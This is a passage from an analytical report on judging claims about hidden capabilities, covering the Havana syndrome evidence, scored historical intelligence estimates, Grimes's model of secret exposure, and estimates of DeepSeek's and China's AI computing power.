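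The agencies also listed four ways they might be wrong. A covert operation could have escaped detection, a foreign laboratory could have made a breakthrough by ignoring Western ethical limits, or a few distinctive injuries could have gone unnoticed among many common ones. Natural illnesses could also have come first and given an adversary the idea of a harassment device. Five components added that if a foreign actor had caused a few cases, it had more likely used something familiar, such as a noise-maker or an incapacitating chemical, than a new weapon.

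### How many cases could a weapon explain?

Much of the early belief in a weapon came from doctors. In 2018 a University of Pennsylvania team described 21 patients from Havana who seemed to have concussion without having hit their heads. In 2019 the team published brain scans of 40 patients and 48 healthy people. On average the patients had about 5% less white matter, the tissue that connects parts of the brain, and weaker connections in networks for hearing and spatial vision. The researchers were unsure whether these differences mattered medically.

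The first study had no control group. Two neuropsychologists, Sergio Della Sala and Roberto Cubelli, also objected that it treated any score below the 40th percentile as impaired. By definition, four in ten healthy people score that low on any one test. On ten unrelated tests, more than 99% of healthy people would have at least one "impaired" score. The second study had controls, but they were not closely matched for occupation or background.

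The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, published two larger studies in March 2024. In *Neuroimaging Findings in US Government Personnel and Their Family Members*, Pierpaoli, Nayak and colleagues (2024) scanned 81 people who had reported incidents and 48 controls of similar age and sex, 29 of whom did similar work. Comparing hundreds of measurements produces some differences by chance, and after the researchers adjusted for this, no significant difference remained. They rescanned 49 of the patients some months later and found very little change, which suggested that no injury was developing.

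*Clinical, Biomarker, and Research Tests Among US Government Personnel* (Chan, Hallett and colleagues, 2024) compared 86 patients with 30 controls. Most test results were similar, but the patients had worse balance and more fatigue, depression and post-traumatic stress. Doctors diagnosed 24 of the patients (28%) with functional neurological disorders, in which the brain works abnormally without visible damage. The symptoms of these disorders are real, and an injury, an illness or severe stress can set them off.

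A normal scan does not prove that nothing happened, since concussion often leaves no visible trace on an MRI. Carlo Pierpaoli, the lead author of the imaging study, acknowledged that an event might have caused the symptoms without the lasting changes that follow severe trauma or a stroke. Delays in scanning also reduced the chance of finding anything. Pierpaoli and colleagues reported that participants waited at least 14 days after the incident for their NIH scans, half waited more than 80 days, and a quarter waited more than 544 days. A CNN article carried by KION also noted that the control group was small and imperfectly matched.

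A bigger limitation is that the NIH compared averages. Suppose a weapon reduced some brain measurement by 10%, and healthy people commonly differ by about as much. With 81 patients and 48 controls, the difference between the two averages would be uncertain by about 1.8 percentage points. If the weapon had hit every patient, the averages would differ by 10%, which would be easy to detect, but if it had hit one in ten, they would differ by only 1%, well within the uncertainty. The study is therefore good evidence against a weapon that caused lasting brain damage in most of the cases, but weak evidence against one that injured a few.

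Two smaller studies looked at function instead of structure. *Distinctive Convergence Eye Movements in an Acquired Neurosensory Dysfunction* (2020) found that eye movements and pupil responses could distinguish Havana patients from healthy people and from people with ordinary concussion, with more than 91% accuracy. Doctors ran these tests soon after the incidents, avoiding the delay that weakened the NIH scans. The result suggests that those patients had something unusual in common but does not identify a cause. *Clinical presentation and engagement with a cognitive rehabilitation clinic* (Marshall, Sullivan and French, 2026) reported on 40 patients at the Walter Reed military hospital. Their scores for thinking skills were normal overall but low for processing speed, which many illnesses can reduce.

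### The case for ordinary causes

Dizziness, headaches and ringing ears are common, and doctors often can't explain them. If one in a thousand of 100,000 government staff and relatives had a sudden, unexplained episode of these symptoms each year, there would be about 1,000 cases in a decade without any attacker. Many of these cases would reach the official list once employers asked people to report them. When the CIA issued its interim findings in January 2022, officials said that only about two dozen of roughly 1,000 reports remained unresolved.

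The sounds had an ordinary explanation in at least some cases. In 2019 the biologists Alexander Stubbs and Fernando Montealegre-Z matched a recording made by an American in Havana to the call of the Indies short-tailed cricket. JASON, a group of independent scientists who advise the US government, had judged in a 2018 report that insects most likely made the sounds in eight of the first 21 incidents. A cricket's call does not make people ill, but someone who mistakes it for a weapon may become frightened and begin to notice every symptom.

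Robert Bartholomew, a medical sociologist, and Robert Baloh, a neurologist, argued in their 2020 book *Havana Syndrome* that the outbreak was a case of mass psychogenic illness, in which symptoms with no physical cause spread through a group under stress. The first people affected knew one another and worked in a country with a long history of harassing American diplomats. Colleagues and officials told them that an unknown weapon might have damaged their brains. People with mass psychogenic illness are not pretending, and worry can prolong dizziness that began with an infection or a migraine. Doctors recognise a condition of this kind, persistent postural-perceptual dizziness, in which the brain keeps overreacting to movement after the original trigger has gone. NIH doctors found it in more than a quarter of their patients and, according to Scientific American, thought that either an outside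 injury or psychological distress could lead to it.

Others have proposed an environmental cause. Canadian researchers suggested in 2019 that pesticides had poisoned Canadian diplomats in Havana, where Cuba was spraying heavily against mosquitoes that carry the Zika virus. That might explain some of the Cuban cases but not those in Vienna or Washington.

The 2022 panel concluded that psychological and social factors alone could not produce the core characteristics, though they might explain other incidents and contribute to long-term symptoms. CBS News reported that at least four Americans had experienced similar symptoms in Frankfurt in 2014, two years before the Havana cases could have made anyone anxious. If those people described the noise and pressure to a doctor at the time, their records would be strong evidence against the idea that fear spread the illness, but the cases would show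 little if they connected the events only after reading about Havana.

No single ordinary cause explains every case, but the case for ordinary causes doesn't require one. The 1,400 reports could include ear infections, migraines, crickets, anxiety and a few attacks. The weapon claim is much less plausible if it has to explain most of the reports. If it explains only a few, it is hardest to confirm or disprove.

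### The recall and the House report

In June 2026, shortly before she left office, Tulsi Gabbard, the director of national intelligence, recalled the 2023 and 2025 assessments and ordered a further review. In a memo, she accused the analysts of limiting collection, relying on an absence of evidence, leaving out intelligence that did not support their conclusions, suppressing alternative analysis and using an "ethically flawed" medical study.

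NIH director Jay Bhattacharya welcomed the recall. According to New India Abroad's *NIH chief Bhattacharya welcomes retraction of Havana Syndrome assessment*, he said the NIH study was still under way when the 2023 assessment used it and was not designed to determine whether an adversary was responsible. He was right on both points. But the assessment described the NIH data as preliminary, and one agency gave that as the reason for its low confidence in the medical evidence. The final results, which the NIH published a year later, were consistent with the preliminary data.

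On 8 December 2026 the House of Representatives published the House Intelligence Committee's *Second Interim Report of Investigation into the Intelligence Community's Mishandling of Anomalous Health Incidents* (2026). Republican investigators had conducted 74 interviews and reviewed about 45,000 pages of documents. Scribner (2026) summarised their allegations in *7 striking revelations from Havana syndrome investigation*. One CIA officer testified that officials had repeatedly told him to join the NIH study before he could get treatment at Walter Reed. The investigators also alleged that government doctors pressed a University of Miami specialist to write "concussion" instead of "brain injury", that in 2018 an NIH researcher asked the Pennsylvania team to delay publishing its scans, citing "geopolitical ramifications", and that CIA colleagues mocked the victims.

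The House Intelligence Committee (2026) said in its own summary that the investigation had led to two criminal referrals to the Justice Department. Its chairman, Rick Crawford, called the NIH results "completely manufactured". Jim Himes, the committee's senior Democrat, disputed some of the findings but agreed that officers had been mistreated. The CIA said it had given the investigators extensive access. The NIH has opened an inquiry into its 2018 to 2022 research on the subject and will bar its staff from doing classified research in their official roles.

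The allegations are serious, but they affect the medical findings differently. Forcing patients into a study breaks a basic rule of research ethics, but it would also tend to fill the study with people ill enough to need treatment, which should make an injury easier to find. Examining some patients more than 1,400 days after their symptoms began, as the House report says the NIH did, makes an injury harder to find. If anyone altered or withheld scans, the results would be worthless. The NIH inquiry can check this by giving the original images to outside radiologists.

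A flawed process makes a conclusion less reliable, but it does not make the opposite conclusion true. By the formula for an empty search, someone who initially thought attacks were 30% likely, and that the agencies' search had an 80% chance of detecting real ones, would have lowered their estimate to about 8%. If officials restricted the search so much that it had a 20% chance of success, the estimate should have fallen only to about 26%. Learning that the search was poor moves the estimate back towards 30% but never above it, so the recall leaves the question open.

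Some people take the alleged interference as a sign that the CIA knew about a weapon, but there are other possible explanations. One CIA official told the investigators that he thought the victims were suffering from mass hysteria, and compared it to the Salem witch trials. Officials who believed that had much the same reason to play down brain injuries as officials protecting a secret. Others may have wanted to avoid blame or a confrontation with Russia.

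The recall and the House report are also less independent than they look. According to the committee, Crawford gave Gabbard classified documents and findings that led to the recall. Crawford (2024) had already argued in *Investigating the Intelligence Community’s Conclusions on Anomalous Health Incidents* that the 2023 assessment lacked analytic integrity, and investigators said then that a foreign adversary was increasingly likely to be behind some incidents. The new public report does not determine a cause or name a culprit. It deals mainly with medical research and largely leaves out the intercepts and site investigations. The committee says its longer, classified report found similar failures in other areas, but outsiders can't judge that evidence.

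### What evidence would settle it

Animal experiments could test whether pulsed radio energy can cause these injuries. Researchers could expose animals to the purchased device at a measured strength and distance, with the device secretly switched off in half the sessions. Examiners who did not know which animals were exposed would then look for damage. If the animals suffered inner ear injuries at the strength a portable device could deliver through a wall, the first link would be much stronger. If they were unharmed at many times that strength, a radio weapon would be very hard to believe in.

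To show that a state has the weapon, investigators need an example with a known history, such as one a defector brings out of a laboratory or police seize from a foreign agent. Research documents are weaker evidence because states study many weapons they never build.

Radio sensors could show whether anyone has used a pulsed radio weapon. A pulse strong enough to injure someone should be easy to record, and the 2022 panel recommended developing detectors. If working sensors covered half of the places where people report incidents, and a weapon caused every incident, recording no pulse in 20 new reports would be almost impossible. If a weapon caused only one in ten incidents, the chance of recording nothing would be 36%, and it would take about 60 reports to bring that chance below 5%. Sensors could therefore quickly rule out a widespread campaign, but ruling out a few attacks would take much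 longer.

Biddle (2026), in *Company That Bragged It Could Track U.S. Spies*, reported that Anomaly 6, an American phone-tracking company, had joined a government task force on the incidents. Analysts could also use phone records to look for the phones of known Russian operatives near each incident. They would have to run the same search for similar addresses and dates with no incident, because Russian agents and American officials live in many of the same capitals and will sometimes be close to each other by chance.

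Other government actions are weak evidence about the cause. *Havana Syndrome Needs Laws With Teeth* (2026), in Foreign Policy in Focus, reported that in July 2026 the Pentagon announced it had paid nearly $3 million to affected personnel, and that it gave its investigating team a name that begins with "Directed Energy". The payments compensate people for being ill, and the new name describes what the team is meant to investigate. Doctors would learn more about how many cases an attack could explain by examining people within hours of an incident, using blood tests and the same eye-movement tests, and comparing them with colleagues who had come to the clinic that week with ordinary vertigo.

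## What the historical cases have in common and where they differ

The six cases contain ten separate claims, because three of them involved more than one.

| Claim | What proved true | Error | What settled it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union will have hundreds of ICBMs by 1961 | It had four | Too high | Satellite photographs, a spy, signs of a failed launch | 4 years (1957–61) |
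| A leak from a military laboratory caused the Sverdlovsk outbreak | It did | None | Scientists' visits after the Soviet collapse | 14 years (1980–94) |
| Soviet-backed forces sprayed toxins in Laos and Cambodia | Almost certainly false | Too high | Pollen analysis, new interviews, laboratories that could not repeat the results | 6 years (1981–87) |
| Soviet biological weapons work is confined to a few military sites | Much of it was under civilian cover | Too low | Defectors, then an official admission | 18 years (1974–92) |
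| Iraq is years away from a nuclear weapon (1990) | It was much closer | Too low | Inspectors, after a war | 1 year |
| Iraq has chemical and biological weapons and is rebuilding its nuclear programme (2002) | It had only old shells and no active programme | Too high | A search, after an invasion | 2 years |
| The CIA learned to control minds | Its programme was real but, on the surviving evidence, failed | Too high | Memos and accounts that escaped destruction | 24 years (1953–77) |
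| The NSA hid a trap door in the DES tables | The designers had hidden a defence | Too high | Outsiders rediscovered the attack | 18 years (1976–94) |
| Academics were the first to invent public-key cryptography | GCHQ had it earlier | Too low | GCHQ released its papers | 21 years (1976–97) |
| A foreign weapon caused Havana syndrome | Unknown | Unknown | Nothing yet | 10 years so far |

Five of the ten claims overestimated a capability, but each had some basis in fact. The Soviet Union did have a long-range missile and a biological weapons programme, Iraq had once had the weapons it was accused of having, the CIA did search for a method of mind control, and the NSA did influence DES. People went wrong on a later question, such as whether the capability worked or had been used.

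In the three underestimates, by contrast, the secret work looked ordinary from outside or followed a method that observers had ruled out. Vaccine factories hid the Soviet programme, Iraq used an enrichment method that the Americans had abandoned, and GCHQ needed only a few mathematicians.

Most answers came from new evidence rather than a better reading of old evidence. The exceptions are embarrassing because simple checks would have exposed two of the errors early, one with a microscope and the other by comparison with the dimensions of an Iraqi rocket. Answers came fastest when outsiders gained control of the territory, but in Iraq that took two wars.

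### What the famous cases leave out

Historians and official inquiries mostly study estimates that went badly wrong, so famous cases are a biased sample. Five overestimates and three underestimates in such a sample don't show how often analysts err, or in which direction. Measuring that requires scoring every estimate of a given kind.

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount, two political scientists, attempted this for nuclear weapons in a 2014 study. An earlier version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examined US intelligence on 16 of the 25 states that may have tried to build a bomb. The United States had overestimated programmes much more often than it had underestimated them or judged them correctly. Montgomery counted nine overestimates among the 16, as Koch reported in *Weapons grade*, and thought that existing policy often distorted the analysis. His example was North Korea, where American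 warnings about uranium enrichment grew more ominous as relations worsened. In 2010 he thought those warnings dubious, but that November North Korea showed a visiting American scientist a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges. Policy may well have shaped the warnings, but they were not baseless, and the score an estimate receives can depend on when it is judged.

Another count reached nearly the opposite result. Alexander Bollfrass compared declassified estimates from several countries and wrote in Good Authority that American and British judgements about nuclear programmes were right well over 90% of the time. He also found that underestimates had been ten times as common as overestimates since the 1960s. Bollfrass counted individual estimates, so a country that analysts judged correctly year after year added a success each time. Montgomery and Mount instead gave one verdict per country, and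 only for countries that may have sought a bomb.

Accuracy also changes over time. Miller (2021), in *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, scored nearly 200 US judgements from 1957 to 1966 about whether particular countries meant to acquire nuclear weapons. Almost 80% were correct overall, but his online appendix shows that yearly accuracy rose from 39% in 1957 to 92% in 1960. Only six of the 14 predictions worded as certainties in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 29 of 31 from 1960 to 1966. The early errors were mostly false alarms about friendly countries such as Canada, Sweden and Japan. Miller attributes the improvement to learning from those failures. Better satellites are an unlikely explanation, because they mostly photographed other countries.

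The most careful scoring of intelligence forecasts comes from Canada. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) studied reports that 15 government analysts of the Middle East and Africa wrote between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had attached numerical probabilities to most of their forecasts for internal use, and two outside experts later recorded what happened. Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% put the probability above 50% for events that happened or below 50% for events that didn't. The forecasts explained 76% of the variation in outcomes, against about 20% for the best experts in an earlier academic study of political forecasting. The analysts were, if anything, too cautious, since their probabilities became more accurate when the researchers moved 75% up to 90% and 25% down to 10%. A larger follow-up, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*,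 found no sign that easy questions explained the good scores.

This success may not carry over to hidden capabilities. Mandel and Barnes scored only unconditional forecasts, which were about 60% of the judgements in the reports, and left out those with ambiguous outcomes. "Iraq has biological weapons" describes the present, so it is not a forecast and has no date by which events will prove it right or wrong. An analyst who forecasts an election learns the result within months, but the claims in the table usually took years to resolve, so analysts had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

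Anyone scoring past estimates also has to decide what counts as correct. In 1969 British intelligence predicted that India would not develop a nuclear capability within five years. India tested a device five years and four months later, so the prediction was literally correct, as Bollfrass notes in *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies*. The study covers American, British and West German estimates on India and Argentina. It found that analysts usually described a country's current nuclear capabilities well but struggled to judge its intentions, and that more information about intentions did not reliably help.

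*How Good Is Your Batting Average?* (Marchio, 2016) counts nearly 150 reviews in which US intelligence agencies tried to score their own estimates between 1955 and 1962. In most of them, the agencies judged the main conclusions sound, but they gave no percentages and their method is unclear. Smith, who wrote the 1958 review of estimates on the Soviet Union, found that the worst errors came from resisting the idea that the Soviet bloc would change. He later argued that even a score of 95% would mean little, because most of the judgements were too easy.

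### The Cuba estimate of September 1962

Special National Intelligence Estimate 85-3-62, issued on 19 September 1962, judged that putting medium- and intermediate-range nuclear missiles in Cuba would be incompatible with Soviet practice and policy, and that a submarine base was more likely. The first medium-range missiles had arrived in Cuba about ten days earlier.

Sherman Kent defended the estimate in *A Crucial Estimate Relived* (1964). His analysts had no direct evidence of the missiles, so they reasoned from Soviet behaviour. Moscow had been cautious in earlier crises, and they thought it must know how strongly Americans felt about Cuba. The CIA's inspector general later searched reports from observers on the island and found eight that might have pointed to the missiles. Kent thought two or three of these should have given analysts pause, but they all arrived after the estimate was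 finished.

Aerial photographs had repeatedly disproved other reports from Cuba, so analysts trusted such reports less. But for about five weeks before a U-2 photographed the missile sites on 14 October, American planners had kept the U-2s away from western Cuba, where the first sites were, because they feared losing an aircraft. The flights had no chance of detecting missiles in areas they did not photograph.

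Kent concluded that his office had missed the Soviet decision because "we could not believe that Khrushchev could make a mistake." He doubted that any method could predict a leader's blunder without hard evidence. He had a point, because events with a one in twenty chance sometimes happen, so one miss does not prove that the probability was wrong. But John McCone, the director of central intelligence, expected the missiles. He had asked what the Soviet anti-aircraft missiles then arriving in Cuba were meant to protect.

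The Cuba estimators and the missile gap estimators made the same kind of mistake in opposite directions. Both had little evidence of deployment and relied on what they thought a sensible Soviet leader would do.

### When states hide a capability and when they show it

Some weapons are useful only while they are secret. *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long's study of military competition in peacetime, describes the trade-off this creates. Opponents may find a way to counter a capability once a state reveals it, but they will not be deterred by one they don't know about. Green and Long conclude that a state is more likely to reveal capabilities that could be duplicated and those that its opponent may be unable to counter. In *Correspondence*, Allison, Herzog and colleagues (2020) raised the further risk that disclosure will spread the technology.

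Intelligence agencies almost never reveal that they have broken a cipher while the success is still useful, because the opponent could then change the cipher. Stealth aircraft can be revealed with less risk, because an opponent cannot quickly replace all its air defence radars. The United States flew the F-117 stealth aircraft in secret from 1981 and acknowledged it in 1988, the same year it unveiled the B-2 stealth bomber. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* uses both aircraft as examples of revealing a weapon for strategic advantage.

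States also hide programs because the work is illegal or shameful, a motive that the trade-off between surprise and deterrence does not cover. The Soviet Union concealed Biopreparat because it had signed a treaty banning the work, and the CIA concealed MKUltra because it was drugging people without their consent. Both would have had this reason for secrecy even if the work had failed.

Silence is evidence about only some kinds of capability. An agency will say nothing whether or not it can break a cipher, so its silence has a likelihood ratio close to 1. But a state that has built a weapon to deter an attack will usually let its enemies know, so a state's silence is some evidence that it has no such weapon.

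Because states can bluff, analysts should give much more weight to capabilities a state has demonstrated than to those it has only claimed. Khrushchev could falsely announce mass production of ICBMs, but the missile tests that US stations tracked would have been harder to fake.

Even demonstrations can mislead. In 1984 a US Army interceptor hit a dummy warhead in space. Ten years later the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that officials had planned to deceive Soviet observers during the earlier tests in the series. If an interceptor passed close to its target, an explosive in the target would go off to make the miss look like a hit. The officials dropped the plan before the successful test.

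### How long a secret lasts

People often say that a large secret cannot last because someone always talks. The physicist David Robert Grimes put this into numbers in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (2016). Suppose that *N* people know a secret and that each has a small chance *p* of exposing it in any year, on purpose or by accident. Grimes's formula for the chance that the secret comes out within *t* years is:

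**chance of exposure = 1 − exp(−t × (1 − (1 − p)^N))**

The inner part, 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, is the chance that at least one person exposes the secret in a given year. Grimes put *p* at about four in a million. With 10,000 people, the chance of exposure is about 3.9% in a given year and about 18% over five years.

Biopreparat kept its purpose hidden for about 15 years, until a senior official first defected. If all its roughly 35,000 staff had known the secret, the formula would give an 86% chance of exposure in that time. But many staff may not have known what their work was for. If only one in ten did, the chance falls to 19%. The number of people who understand a secret matters much more than the total number of staff, and is harder to find out.

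The formula also treats the yearly chance of exposure as a rate, so that rate can never exceed one exposure a year. If a million people knew a secret, the formula would give a 63% chance of exposure within a year, whereas a million independent chances of four in a million would combine to give 98%. In its simple form, the formula assumes that *N* stays constant. If people die or leave, the analyst has to add up the risk year by year. Using only the current *N* would make the chance that the secret has already come out fall over time, which is impossible.

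The more serious objection concerns *p*, which Grimes estimated from three secrets that did come out: the NSA's mass surveillance, flawed forensic work at the FBI, and the Tuskegee study, in which US health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades. He used the lowest resulting value, to be generous to the conspirators. But his sample could not include secrets that nobody has exposed, and nobody knows what proportion of secrets those are. If there were nine of them, of the same size and duration, for every one that came out, the true *p* would be about ten times lower, and the 18% would fall to about 2%.

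Grimes's model is more useful for comparing claims than for calculating a probability. Whatever the value of *p*, a secret that needs 10,000 knowing participants is much more fragile than one that needs 50, as GCHQ's did. The model also leaves out searches by outsiders. MKUltra's surviving papers were found because Marks requested them, after almost everyone who knew about the programme had kept quiet.

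### Working rules

Analysts should answer the four questions about a hidden capability separately. The yellow rain allegation looked more plausible because the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme, but the evidence that such weapons had been used consisted of pollen and unreliable interviews.

Analysts should calculate what traces a programme of the claimed size must leave before they argue about what a failed search proves. Roland Inlow did this calculation when he estimated how many construction workers 500 Soviet missiles would need.

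When someone gains from an estimate, as the US Air Force did from estimates of a large Soviet missile force, that is only a reason to check the evidence more closely. The US government had the same interest in accusing Moscow over Sverdlovsk as over yellow rain, and it was right about Sverdlovsk.

A second team that starts from different assumptions can expose a weak argument. British analysts had much the same intelligence as the Americans on Soviet ICBMs and came closer to the truth. Choosing people who only sound different works less well. Kent described an intelligence service that hired former communists to imitate the Kremlin, and they produced impeccable Marxist answers that no Soviet leader would have considered. Team B also started from different assumptions, but its assumptions were worse, so a second team's estimates need scoring as much as the first's.

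Estimating how likely a threat is should be kept separate from deciding whether to prepare for it. If a precaution costs 1 unit and prevents a loss of 50, it is worth taking whenever the chance of the loss is above 2%, so a president can act on a 5% risk without anyone pretending it is likely. Smith thought the Cuba estimators probably wanted to tell the president that the missiles were unlikely but that he should prepare for them anyway. Kent warned that estimators who always report the worst case will either lose their audience or frighten it into a bad decision.

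Finally, analysts should write down in advance what would change their minds. Kent's office normally reissued an estimate only if new evidence was firm and pointed to a significant change. Under that rule, several weak reports can each fail to prompt a new estimate even though they matter together. Suppose analysts thought there was a 5% chance of missiles in Cuba, then received three independent reports, each three times as likely if the missiles were there as if they were not. Together, the reports would raise the chance to 59%. Kent argued that among thousands of reports, some will support almost any theory. If that makes each report only 1.5 times as likely, the three would raise the chance only to 15%, which might still justify a flight over western Cuba.

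These rules sometimes conflict. To calculate what traces a programme must leave, analysts have to assume how the other side would build it, and that assumption can be a form of mirror-imaging. Calculations based on large military sites would have missed Biopreparat. One remedy is to do the calculation twice, once for the programme the analysts' own engineers would build and once for the cheapest or best-disguised version that could still work.

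Choosing only disinterested people for a second team can also exclude those with the needed expertise. The Energy Department's centrifuge experts were right about Iraq's aluminium tubes, but they worked for one of the agencies in the dispute. An adversary who sees a list of indicators can use it to plan a deception, and William Whalen, who spied for Moscow, had access to the American missile estimates. Analysts can reduce this risk by keeping the list secret and choosing indicators that are hard to fake. Publishing the list lets others hold them to it but removes some of that protection.

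## China's AI: hidden chips, DeepSeek and the idea of a secret state project

In December 2024 DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou that grew out of a hedge fund, released V3, a language model close to the best American ones. R1, which works through a problem step by step before answering, followed in January 2025. DeepSeek reported that the final training of V3 had used 2,048 Nvidia chips and cost $5.576 million, a small fraction of what people in the industry thought such a model needed. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, more than any company had ever lost in a day. Some Americans thought the figures were misleading and that DeepSeek was hiding most of its chips. Enough evidence has since come out to roughly judge that claim.

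### How many chips DeepSeek had

DeepSeek had a motive to hide chips, because the United States has restricted sales of the best AI chips to China, including Nvidia's H100, since October 2022. Nvidia could still sell Chinese customers the H800, a version with slower links between chips, until October 2023. Later it could sell them the much weaker H20.

In January 2025 Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said on television that he understood DeepSeek to have about 50,000 H100s, which it could not discuss because of the export controls. Dylan Patel, a semiconductor analyst, had already guessed that it had upwards of 50,000 "Hopper" chips. This was a smaller claim, because Hopper is the Nvidia generation that includes the H800 and the H20 as well as the H100. At the end of January Patel's firm divided the 50,000 into about 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s, some of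 them still on order, and estimated that DeepSeek also had 10,000 older chips. An H800 matches the H100's peak computing speed, but an H20 reaches only about 15% of it. The 50,000 Hopper chips therefore had the combined peak speed of about 24,500 H100s, half of what Wang had said. The estimate drew on the firm's knowledge of the chip trade, which outsiders could not check.

Outsiders could check the training cost. DeepSeek's V3 paper calculated it by multiplying 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The paper stated that this total excluded earlier research and experiments. The total also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips. *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) gives a standard rule for the number of operations needed to train a model, which is six times the number of parameters (adjustable values) the model uses at once,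 times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, the rule gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. To do that work in the reported chip-hours, each H800 had to run at about a sixth of its peak speed in the low-precision format that DeepSeek mostly used, so the run did not need more chips than the company reported.

Anyone can count the parameters by downloading the model, but the token count is DeepSeek's own figure. DeepSeek could have used 2,048 chips for the final run and still owned 50,000, because a developer also needs chips for experiments and for serving users. Cunningham estimates that the final run may account for a fifth or less of a model's total computing. It was therefore wrong to take $5.6 million as the price of building DeepSeek, or to treat a larger stock of chips as proof that the figure was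 a lie.

In September 2025, in material published with a paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek acknowledged that it owned chips the V3 paper had not mentioned. These were A100s, a generation older than the H100, and the company had used them in preparatory work on R1. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had also obtained large volumes of H100s, while Nvidia said that its review had found only lawfully acquired H800s. In February 2026 another American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its next model on Blackwell chips, which are a generation newer than the H100 and which Nvidia may not sell to China. The official expected the company to remove technical signs of this from the model. Neither official published any evidence.

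The best evidence on DeepSeek's chip total is a leaked transcript, circulated in July 2026, of a four-hour meeting that May at which its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered investors' questions. 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026), from the technology desk of the Chinese broadcaster Phoenix, quotes him as saying that the company had about 20,000 "H-equivalent" chips, presumably meaning H100s, and that most had arrived in the previous month or two. If so, it had fewer than 10,000 in early 2026, and the claim of 50,000 H100s a year before was at least five times too high. Even Patel's estimate of a mixture of chips would have been more than twice too high.

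Bloomberg could not authenticate the transcript but reported that DeepSeek had paused a fundraising round, partly because Liang was frustrated by the posts (Fortune, 2026). According to EconoTimes' *DeepSeek Transcript Puts Continual Learning at Center of AI Research* (2026), a Chinese newspaper said that an institution involved in the investment had verified the record, though DeepSeek has not confirmed it. The transcript is therefore probably genuine, but Liang may not have told investors everything. He was raising money to buy chips, so he had a reason to stress the shortage, and he would have had a reason to leave out any smuggled chips. His total might also exclude chips that DeepSeek rented. However, a founder takes a legal risk by understating his company's main asset to prospective investors.

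The US government's tests of DeepSeek's models are mild evidence against a large hidden stock of chips, because a company with 50,000 H100s would probably have used them to build something stronger. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones. The best American model did better on almost every test and solved over 20% more of the software engineering and hacking tasks. One American model also cost 35% less on average to reach similar performance, which weakened DeepSeek's reputation for low cost. The Commerce Department also enforces the export controls, so it had some interest in showing that they worked, but others could run the same tests on downloaded copies of the models.

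### How outsiders estimate China's computing power

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would have the same peak speed. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains the conversion and adds that the US government cannot know how Chinese developers use their compute without better information about who buys and rents it. Analysts combine several sources because none covers everything.

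The most direct method is to count what Chinese factories make. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, estimate that Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, produces roughly 25 times less computing power than Nvidia. Counting factory output would once have been misleading, because most of Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips contained silicon made in Taiwan. SemiAnalysis, Patel's firm, reported that Huawei had got round US sanctions by buying about $500 million of wafers through another company, Sophgo. The US government and a firm that dissects chips discovered the Taiwanese silicon by taking apart Ascend chips, which they could get because Huawei sells them. Chips that a state kept for itself would be much harder to obtain.

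Import figures cover the legal trade. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that about 10% of the world's AI compute has gone to China since 2022 and 72% to the United States. Smuggled chips are harder to count. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Prosecutions cover only the smugglers who get caught. One network that prosecutors exposed in December 2025 had handled at least $160 million of Nvidia chips, or perhaps 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

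Legal sales could matter more than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that US exports of three million H200s, an improved H100, to China in 2026 would provide more computing power than China could make for itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. Chinese companies also rent Nvidia chips in other countries. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented capacity at about a million H100-equivalents in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

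Satellite photographs can show what is at a particular site. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), Cottier and Bye of the research group Epoch AI used them to study one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. Almost all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling equipment limits how many chips a building can hold. Cottier and Bye identified the type, size and number of cooling units on each roof and calculated how much heat the units could remove. One zone of the campus had so few cooling units that it probably held no powerful AI chips. Four other buildings could support up to 286 megawatts of computing equipment. Vapour above a cooling tower, and blurred colours where fans were turning, showed that buildings were running.

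They then assumed that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gave an estimate of about 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B chips in operation, equivalent to 81,000 H100s, with a 90% range from 36,000 to 141,000. Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the world's largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing power. Epoch searched the main Chinese data centre regions and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

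| Stock of computing power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek in May 2026, according to the leaked transcript | about 20,000 |
| Huawei's Horinger site, November 2026 | about 81,000 |
| All Ascend 910C chips sold by March 2026 | about 690,000 |
| Foreign cloud capacity that Chinese companies use, 2026 | about 1,000,000 |
| SpaceX's Colossus 2 | about 1,100,000 |

The third figure converts Epoch's estimate of 907,000 chips sold at 0.76 of an H100 each.

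The weakest assumption in the Horinger estimate is the type of chip, which satellites cannot see. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that 170 megawatts supports the installed chips. If the buildings held smuggled Blackwell chips, which draw about 1.8 kilowatts each with their servers and have about 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, the same electricity would support about 236,000 H100-equivalents. That is three times the published estimate but only about a fifth of Colossus 2. Electrical power therefore sets a useful upper limit on computing capacity even when analysts are wrong about the chips.

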